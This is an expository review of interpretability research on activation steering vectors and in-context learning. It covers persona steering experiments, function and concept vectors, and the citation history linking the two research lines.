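They tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say, and each set belongs to a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The demonstrations were other questions from the set, answered as the persona would. The steering vector came from contrastive activation addition.

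For each persona, the researchers combined 29 steering strengths with 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples. They averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples, which produced a grid of 725 values. Then they left out two or three neighboring strengths at a time, fitted the parameters to the rest of the grid and predicted the missing values. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

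The correlation was also 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tended to endorse, such as an interest in science. The equation also worked on a task without personas, where the demonstrations followed a fixed scheme of wrong sentiment labels (0.96).

### How many examples offset a steering vector

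Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Take the invented values $a=3$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\alpha=0.5$, so that the exponent is 2:

| Steering strength | Calculation | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (3 / 1.5)² | 4 |
| 0 | (6 / 1.5)² | 16 |
| −1 | (9 / 1.5)² | 36 |

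Without steering, the probability of the persona's answer is 5% after four examples, 50% after 16 and 95% after 36. Steering against the persona with a strength of one raises the number of examples needed by 20, while steering toward it with the same strength lowers the number by only 12, because later examples have less effect.

The predicted crossing points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. This is a harder test than the correlation over the whole grid, because long stretches of the grid have a probability close to one and are easy to predict.

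### What a good fit to behavior leaves open

Two separate mechanisms could produce this equation for the probability of an answer. Suppose the examples act through a few attention heads that contribute $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, and the steering vector acts through feed-forward blocks that contribute $am$. Their outputs add in the residual stream, so the total would still be $am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. The two interventions would share only the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

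The experiment does rule out the trivial explanation that the vector works just by making "Yes" more likely, because the persona's answer is "No" to half of the questions.

The theory assumes that demonstrations move the activation along the steering direction. An exploratory experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples of the persona. A single example made the vector's direction suddenly less similar to that of the ordinary steering vector, and the new vectors had a weaker effect than ordinary vectors of the same length. If one fixed direction represented the persona, the examples shouldn't have changed it so abruptly. The researchers call the weaker effect counterintuitive and do not explain it.

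The fit also applies to averages over many prompts, which a constant shift can describe even if it doesn't describe individual prompts. According to the theory, steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for each prompt, but Tan and colleagues found that its effect on single questions often had the wrong sign.

At large steering strengths, the equation fails even for averages. Strengthening the prior should push the probability toward zero or one, but in the experiments the probability drifted to 0.5, even after many examples. The researchers attribute this to activations leaving the range in which the model represents the persona linearly.

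To test whether demonstrations and steering vectors act through the same mechanism, one could disable the components that demonstrations depend on and check whether the steering vector for the same persona still works. If the vector kept its full effect, it would have to be acting through something other than those components. The equation could still predict behavior accurately whether or not the mechanism is shared.

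### Prompting as a kind of steering

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) gives a different argument for a common mechanism, that prompting is itself a type of activation steering, with a separate intervention at each token. In one sense this must be true of any text placed before a query, as the algebra behind in-context vectors shows. The claim is substantive only if the changes that prompts cause resemble the vectors that researchers build. The paper itself replaces the usual fixed coefficient with one computed for each activation, to model the effects of prompting more closely.

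*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) finds that how well steering compares with prompting depends on the target. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 on average, compared with 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The second gap could mean that prompts and vectors change different internal quantities, but it doesn't prove this. A name in a prompt lets the model retrieve many facts about a person, and a single direction may not hold enough information to do the same.

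Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) reply directly to the Bayesian account in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited vocabulary and context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these activations will almost certainly not produce another. Mishra and colleagues prove this for difference-of-means vectors, under assumptions about how the model's weights were produced, and conclude that steering and in-context learning are not mechanistically equivalent.

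The theorem is sound but sets a very strict standard. It builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation either. By that standard, two prompts with different demonstrations of antonyms wouldn't share a mechanism, although they clearly might. A more relevant test is whether the activations agree in the respects that later layers use, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

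The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, adding demonstrations eventually changed the behavior in the same way as steering, but it moved the activations further from the steered ones. This is evidence against a simple match between the two. However, any long addition to a prompt moves the activations, and total distance doesn't distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

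### Demonstrations and instructions for the same task

A common mechanism would be more plausible if a model had one representation for each task, which any suitable prompt could activate. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have such a representation in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, which compares demonstrations with written instructions. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task, so one might expect both to use the same attention heads.

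The study covers 50 tasks and 12 Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, a larger Llama model wrote many instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. They then extracted function vectors from these instructions, using almost the same procedure as for demonstrations. Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so the control prompts instead contained random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for another task.

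Adding the resulting vectors to bare queries raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the two kinds of prompt shared only seven of the 20 heads with the largest effects in the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and only four in the two 8-billion-parameter ones. This overlap is small but greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average.

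Davidson and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads matters for the other kind of prompt. These are the average indirect effects in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Heads selected with | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Each set of heads has its largest effect on the kind of prompt used to select it. Its effect on the other kind is smaller but still hundreds of times that of a typical head, perhaps partly because the two sets share four heads. Instruction heads matter more for demonstrations than demonstration heads do for instructions. The researchers found the same asymmetry in most tests of vectors built from one set's average outputs on the other kind of prompt.

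Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering.

In the OLMo family, the second mechanism may develop after pretraining. Function vectors from demonstrations worked in all four models, including the one that was only pretrained. Vectors from instructions became more effective after fine-tuning on example answers, and again after training on human preferences.

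These results make it less likely that a model represents a task the same way regardless of how the prompt specifies it. Researchers often build steering vectors, such as persona vectors, from written instructions. If instructions and demonstrations work through mostly different heads, there is no obvious reason to expect a vector made from instructions to act through the same mechanism as demonstrations.

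The results also complicate Brumley and colleagues' explanation for why function vectors are weak on broad traits, which was that traits depend on more heads than precise tasks do. Davidson and colleagues found that the effects of instructions were spread over more heads than the effects of demonstrations, even on the same simple tasks. So how concentrated the effect is depends partly on the form of the prompt.

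Some of the difference between the heads may come from the controls. Random text conveys even less about a task than shuffled demonstrations do, so some of the instruction heads may signal only that there is a task to do. Davidson and colleagues found broadly similar heads with all three kinds of control text, although instructions for other tasks gave a somewhat different set. They also acknowledge that another method might find a common representation that function vectors miss.

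### Heads that represent a relation and heads that carry it out

A model may represent a concept along one direction and use another to perform the corresponding task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* tests this for seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and plurals. Each relation appears in three formats: ordinary demonstrations in English, demonstrations in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

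The researchers scored each head for consistency across formats by comparing its outputs for all pairs of prompts and checking whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs. They then added up the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector, and compared it with an ordinary function vector.

The function vectors depended heavily on format. For the same relation, vectors from ordinary demonstrations and from multiple-choice questions were almost at right angles to each other. One example shows what this means for the output. A prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended in "salty", and the researchers added an antonym vector to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table lists the token whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points:

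| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English demonstrations | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French demonstrations | "su", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The token "su" begins "sucré", French for "sweet", and each answer in the multiple-choice prompts begins with an opening bracket. The function vector therefore encoded the format as well as the relation, while the concept vector favored the English antonym every time.

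Yet the concept heads had little causal effect even when the researchers patched activations from one format into another, a test that should favor them. In each of the six combinations, the five heads with the largest effects included one to four of the function-vector heads but none of the top five concept heads.

Concept vectors also had little effect on zero-shot prompts. They did work on the mixed prompts, which already contained the relation alongside a competing one. The researchers conclude that concept vectors, unlike function vectors, cannot start a task and can only strengthen one that the prompt has already suggested.

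The Bayesian equation could also explain part of this. Adding 3 to the log-odds raises a probability from 0.03% to 0.7% if the log-odds start at −8, but from 27% to 88% if they start at −1. A weak vector could therefore look useless on a bare query and effective in a mixed prompt, without any difference in kind. The study reports changes in probability and accuracy, which can't separate the two explanations. Weakness alone wouldn't account for the different heads, though, or for the function vectors' dependence on format.

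The study weakens the inference that if a direction represents a concept, the model performs the task through that direction. It doesn't test steering vectors built from the whole residual stream, which includes the outputs of both kinds of heads. Even if such a vector clearly encodes a trait, its effect could come from either kind of head, or from neither.

### An edit that the model computes from

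The remaining premise is that later layers use the changed activation as they would use a natural one. Shih and colleagues first built a case where this premise holds, to show what success would look like. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one token without changing the written text.

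After the edit, the model's next state was the result of applying the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. In Mistral-7B, the rates were 93% and 94%. These results indicate that the model computed from the edited bit, since its next state wouldn't depend properly on the next move if it merely preferred a different answer.

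The edit was the difference between two average activations, restricted to a small subspace. An ordinary difference of means can therefore set a value that the model then uses.

Shih and colleagues then built a function vector for the same task under the first set of rules. It produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But it changed the activation about twice as much as the direct edit did, and in a mostly different direction (cosine similarity 0.25). At most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit used. The two methods therefore achieved similar success through quite different changes to the activation, although later layers might still convert one change into the other.

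### Whether a function vector recreates the natural activation

The second half of the study uses ordinary word tasks, forming past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers chose a layer and coefficient where the function vector worked well, then tested it on 64 new shuffled-label prompts per model. Each prompt had a matching version with correct demonstrations, so they knew which activation the model naturally reaches when the demonstrations show the task.

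If a function vector works by recreating that activation, two things should follow. Copying the natural activation into the shuffled run at the same layer should work too, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two runs. The scores below measure how far each intervention moves the model toward the correct answer. A score of one stands for the effect of copying the natural activation at the last token in that layer and every later one:

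| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, tuned strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural difference, enlarged to the vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

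Neither prediction held. The natural activation and the function vector at natural size both had almost no effect at that layer. The vectors that did have an effect were 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama.

The vector's direction matters more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, only the function vector for Spanish worked, so its effect didn't come only from its size. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the one for past tenses. A researcher who tested only the intended vector in Qwen would have seen it work and might have wrongly concluded that it encoded the task.

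The failure of the natural activation seems to conflict with the result from Hendel and colleagues, who replaced the state at one layer and kept most of the accuracy. The choice of layer probably explains much of the discrepancy. Shih and colleagues intervened at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but all the heads that make up their function vectors are in later layers. Those heads haven't yet written to the residual stream at that point, so the natural activation there probably doesn't contain what the function vector contains.

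The result therefore counts against the idea that a function vector recreates the natural activation *at the layer where researchers add it*. The vector may still reproduce early something that the model would naturally write a few layers later. A comparison just after the selected heads would test that more fairly. Shih and colleagues caution that the task state may be in another layer or spread over several activations, and that they studied only one task and one layer per model.

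They also tested whether the model converts the added vector into its own task state, by adding the vector at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the early layers had already used the vector to set up the task, the effect should have survived. It disappeared unless they waited to subtract the vector until about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen, or layer 18 or later of 32 in Llama. This is evidence against a quick conversion, but not necessarily against a shared mechanism, because the natural outputs of function-vector heads also stay in the residual stream, and later layers may use both directly.

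In a further test, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers swapped the labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%, so the models could use the prompt to work out which label was correct. The function vector's effect didn't reverse when the labels were swapped, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label.

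## Whether the two groups of researchers used each other's work

The two groups did not cite each other at first. The first versions of the papers by Hendel et al. and Todd et al., both from October 2023, cite no research on activation steering. Two of the main steering papers still cite neither paper in their 2024 revisions. The researchers may still have known of each other's work, and other people soon began to combine the methods.

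### The order of publication

Steering is the older line of research. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) credits two earlier papers with pioneering it. In 2022, Nishant Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made an unmodified model produce particular sentences. In 2023, Evan Hernandez, Belinda Li and Jacob Andreas learned how a model encodes facts in its activations and edited those facts there.

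Eight papers then appeared in seven months of 2023: inference-time intervention in June; Activation Addition in August; representation engineering, task vectors and function vectors in October; in-context vectors in November; and mean-centring and contrastive activation addition in December. At that pace, failing to cite a paper that was a few weeks old means little. It means more when the missing paper is Subramani's, which had been out for over a year, or when a later revision still lacks the citation.

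| Version | Line of work | Citations to the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues, October 2023 | In-context learning | None |
| Todd and colleagues, October 2023 | In-context learning | None |
| Jorgensen and colleagues, December 2023 | Steering | Function vectors |
| Function-vector paper, revised February 2024 | In-context learning | Six papers, including in-context vectors |
| Panickssery and colleagues, revised July 2024 | Steering | In-context vectors only |
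| Turner and colleagues, revised October 2024 | Steering | In-context vectors only |

Most of the 21 references in Hendel and colleagues' paper concern in-context learning or the models they tested. The references closest to steering cover soft prompts, which are input vectors that researchers train to make a model perform a task, and the weight-space vectors of Ilharco and colleagues, from whom Hendel and colleagues took the term "task vector".

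The first version of the function-vector paper has a longer survey of earlier work, including a paragraph on how models can represent tasks. Todd and colleagues say there that other methods train a model to create such representations, while they look for ones that a pretrained model already contains. Activation Addition doesn't train anything either, but they don't mention it. The February 2024 revision has a sentence citing Subramani, Li, Turner, Zou, Liu and Rimsky (Panickssery's name at the time). The function-vector group therefore acknowledged the steering research within four months of the first version.

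The steering researchers went longer without citing the other line. Panickssery and colleagues cite 28 works in their July 2024 revision, but none on function vectors or task vectors, although the first paper on function vectors had come out nine months earlier. They do discuss in-context vectors as a way to reduce toxicity and change style, but don't mention the method's connection to in-context learning. They note that it acts on different activations and more layers than their own method.

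A table in Turner and colleagues' October 2024 revision sorts earlier methods by how researchers obtain the vector. It covers differences after fine-tuning, gradient searches, differences in attention heads that track truth, and differences between prompt pairs, but not vectors taken from demonstrations. Turner and colleagues also argue that being able to combine activations from separate runs is evidence of compositional representations, and they mention arithmetic on weights as independent evidence. Todd and colleagues' experiments adding and subtracting function vectors would have been a closer parallel, because those also combine activations.

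The same revision describes in-context vectors as work that "followed ours" and elsewhere calls that work contemporaneous. Both descriptions could fit a gap of three months, but neither shows that Liu and colleagues got the idea from Activation Addition.

### A common background

Both lines add vectors to the residual stream, and their references suggest that the two groups could easily have come up with this separately. Todd and colleagues take their equation for the residual stream from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. Turner and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that each attention block adds an independent vector. Adding one more vector is a natural experiment for someone who already thinks of a model as a running sum.

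Both groups also cite an older source, the arithmetic on word embeddings that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues described in 2013. Turner and colleagues treat it as a precedent for steering, but Todd and colleagues use antonyms to argue that function vectors must work differently. Both groups, like Hendel and colleagues, cite a paper on induction heads, a paper on editing facts stored in a model, and the work of Ilharco and colleagues on weight arithmetic.

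Much of the early steering research appeared in blog posts. Zou and colleagues, for example, describe Activation Addition as the culmination of a series of posts. Academics might have missed such posts or chosen not to cite them, but both October papers on in-context learning cite one whose method they used, nostalgebraist's post on the logit lens. It was published on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers.

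Independent discoveries can still belong to one line of research. Turner and colleagues discuss Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention in detail and explain how their own method differs, though they say the two were developed independently. Task vectors and function vectors were also discovered independently. Research on steering and research on in-context learning stayed separate because for some time neither group treated the other's results as relevant to its own question.

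*Representation Engineering* suggests one reason by contrasting two ways of studying a network. Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up and tries to explain behavior through circuits, which are connections between individual neurons or features. Zou and colleagues work from the top down, starting with representations spread over many neurons. They list in-context learning among the abilities for which researchers have found circuits, but doubt that circuits can ever explain a whole network, partly because some networks still work well after researchers remove entire layers.

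The search for function-vector heads builds on the circuit research, so a supporter of the top-down approach might have seen it as a different kind of project. But the two approaches overlap, since a function vector is itself a representation and inference-time intervention steers models by changing selected heads. Brumley and colleagues later used the same two labels in the title of their comparison, calling function vectors bottom-up and in-context vectors top-down.

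### Shared co-authors and funding

The researchers had closer personal ties than their citations suggest. David Bau, the senior author on function vectors, had earlier written a paper with four of the five researchers behind inference-time intervention: Kenneth Li (the first author), Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg. The team studied a model trained on the board game Othello and changed its behavior by editing its activations.

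The two groups are also connected through a 2023 paper on how models decode relations. Todd and colleagues took five of their datasets from it, including landmarks paired with countries and athletes paired with sports. The paper's eight authors include Bau and Arnab Sen Sharma from the function-vector group and Wattenberg from the group behind inference-time intervention. Its first author, Evan Hernandez, also led the research on editing facts that Turner and colleagues count among the origins of activation engineering.

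Yet the first version of the function-vector paper doesn't cite inference-time intervention, the Othello research or Hernandez's paper on editing facts. There were so many co-authors in common that someone in the group had probably heard of at least some of this work. More likely, they didn't see how a method for making answers truthful related to how models learn tasks from examples. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a missing citation as proof of ignorance, or personal contact as proof that ideas were exchanged.

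The funding overlaps too. Todd and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, for computing resources. The center also led the research on representation engineering, and both the first author, Andy Zou, and the last, Dan Hendrycks, were affiliated with it. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, also supported four of the six function-vector authors. Hendel and colleagues had a grant from the European Research Council.

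These links are weaker evidence of exchange than the shared co-authors, since an organization can provide computing time without discussing the research. They do show that work on function vectors had some connection to AI safety. Todd and colleagues write in their ethics statement that they want to make models easier to "audit, understand, and control". They also warn that someone could use such methods to inject functions that cause undesirable behavior, which is a risk of steering.

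### From citing to using

Jorgensen and colleagues made the first clear use of material from the function-vector research. Two months after the function-vector paper, they listed naming a country's capital as an application of activation steering, alongside making text more loving or more truthful. They also used that paper's six main tasks and zero-shot test to show that subtracting an average activation improved accuracy.

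The steering paper adopted the tasks and test from Todd and colleagues, but it improved the layer average, which they had used only as a baseline. It left out the step that distinguishes a function vector from an ordinary average, the selection of attention heads, which it describes as a more complicated method.

Jorgensen and colleagues say that research on word embeddings directly inspired the subtraction, which was not an established steering technique either. In that research, Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath had improved word vectors in 2018 by subtracting their mean. Jorgensen and colleagues applied the idea to toxicity, story genres and word tasks in the same paper. It is more accurate to say that both lines gained from research on word embeddings than that steering passed a finished method to in-context learning.

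In-context vectors are another early case of the two lines of research mixing. Both steering revisions from 2024 treat them as a steering method, as does a later paper by the researchers who introduced them. This helps explain how steering researchers could cite a paper with "in-context" in its title without taking up the research on how in-context learning works.

The obvious thing for steering researchers to borrow from function vectors was the search for important heads by activation patching. They could have patched heads between honest and dishonest prompts, for example, and built an honesty vector from those with the largest effects. Panickssery and colleagues instead list as an advantage that their method works on the residual stream "without searching for individual attention heads". They are comparing it with inference-time intervention, but the same reasoning applies to function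 vectors. For someone who wants a practical way to control a model, averaging a few hundred activation differences is less work than patching every head.

Panickssery and colleagues also suggest, as future work, steering at points outside the residual stream to learn where a model represents a behavior. Todd and colleagues had already done something similar for tasks by testing each attention head separately, but Panickssery and colleagues don't connect their suggestion to that work.

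Steering researchers took up fact editing from interpretability research, partly from earlier work by Bau that was separate from function vectors. He co-wrote the paper that introduced ROME, a method for changing a fact by editing a model's weights, and researchers in both lines cite it. Turner and colleagues compare ROME to one of their own vectors, which changes what a model writes about the Eiffel Tower. Zou and colleagues adapted the test by using representation control to make a model place the tower in Rome, and they call this kind of edit a canonical task.

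### Separate tests and rivals

No group ran a method from the other line in its experiments. The choice of comparison methods is better evidence of whether the groups used each other's work than a list of related work, because running another method takes effort. Turner and colleagues compare Activation Addition with prompting and with two methods that adjust the model's word probabilities as it writes. Panickssery and colleagues compare their method with system prompts and fine-tuning. The function-vector paper compares its vectors with the layer average and with vectors optimized to decode to the same words.

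The two groups' tests hardly overlapped either. Inference-time intervention, representation engineering and contrastive activation addition were all tested on TruthfulQA, so their results could be related to one another. Panickssery and colleagues took most of their other questions from a collection that Anthropic wrote to study risks from advanced AI. Todd and colleagues built their tasks from word lists, translation dictionaries and pairs generated with ChatGPT.

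Even when both groups studied sentiment, they used different tasks. Todd and colleagues had a model read a sentence from a film review and label it "positive" or "negative". Turner and colleagues gave a model the start of a review and tried to make the continuation express the opposite sentiment. Scores on the two tasks can't be compared, because one measures whether a label is correct and the other measures whether the tone changed.

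This changed when other researchers compared the methods directly. Brumley and colleagues tested function vectors on tone and in-context vectors on word tasks. Peng and colleagues used task vectors, function vectors and in-context vectors as baselines for their own method on questions about images. Saglam and colleagues did the same with function vectors and in-context vectors on numerical functions. Apart from the tests of tone, these comparisons used tasks with a correct answer, where function vectors are a natural method to compare against.

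### How later papers group the methods

Recent papers group the methods differently. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues puts functions and tasks in separate categories, while Peng and colleagues, and Zhou, McCoy and Frank, use one name for several of the methods.

The experiments show the connection between the two groups more clearly than the names do. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva and colleagues test function vectors and task vectors to see how reliable steering is. Shih and colleagues study what activation steering changes inside a model, and use function vectors for their main tests on word tasks. Both papers treat function vectors as an example of steering from the start. Conversely, *Belief Dynamics* uses a contrastive steering vector to study how demonstrations work.

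Some research on word tasks also mixes the two groups' methods. *Steerable but Not Decodable* and Adler and colleagues both build function vectors by subtraction, much as steering researchers do. The similarity doesn't prove that the researchers in either case took the step from a steering paper, because subtracting a baseline is common throughout statistics.

Research on traits shows less influence from function vectors. The best-known recent method, persona vectors, uses no demonstrations and doesn't look for important attention heads. In both respects it follows contrastive activation addition.

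### Separation, convergence or one-way borrowing

The original groups worked separately in 2023, and the two steering revisions show little change among the steering researchers a year later. The lines are no longer fully separate, because many researchers who study how these vectors work now discuss both function vectors and steering vectors in the same paper. Most of the work combining the two came from outside the original groups, such as from Jorgensen and colleagues at Imperial College London and King's College London.

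"One-way borrowing" describes the original groups' citations fairly well. Todd and colleagues added citations of steering research to their paper, but the steering groups didn't cite them in their own 2024 revisions. The phrase describes the exchange of methods less well. Some function-vector research adopted baseline subtraction from steering, while searching for heads by patching had no comparable effect on the main methods for steering traits. But steering research did adopt tasks and tests from function-vector research, beginning with the steering paper by Jorgensen and colleagues, and function vectors have since become a standard object of study in steering research.

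Six versions of five papers are a small sample for judging two fields. The two steering revisions also aren't independent. Alexander Turner is an author of both, so the omission of function vectors may partly reflect what one person had read or thought relevant. Papers that compare the methods have the opposite bias because they have to cite both lines of research, so we can't use them to estimate how many people who steer honesty or sycophancy have tried a function vector.

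A citation database could give a better answer. For each year since 2023, one could count how many of the papers that cite Activation Addition or contrastive activation addition also cite the function-vector paper. Someone would then have to read those papers to see which used its method or tasks, because many citations only appear in a long list of related work. Counting papers on traits separately would show whether the exchange extends beyond research on word tasks.
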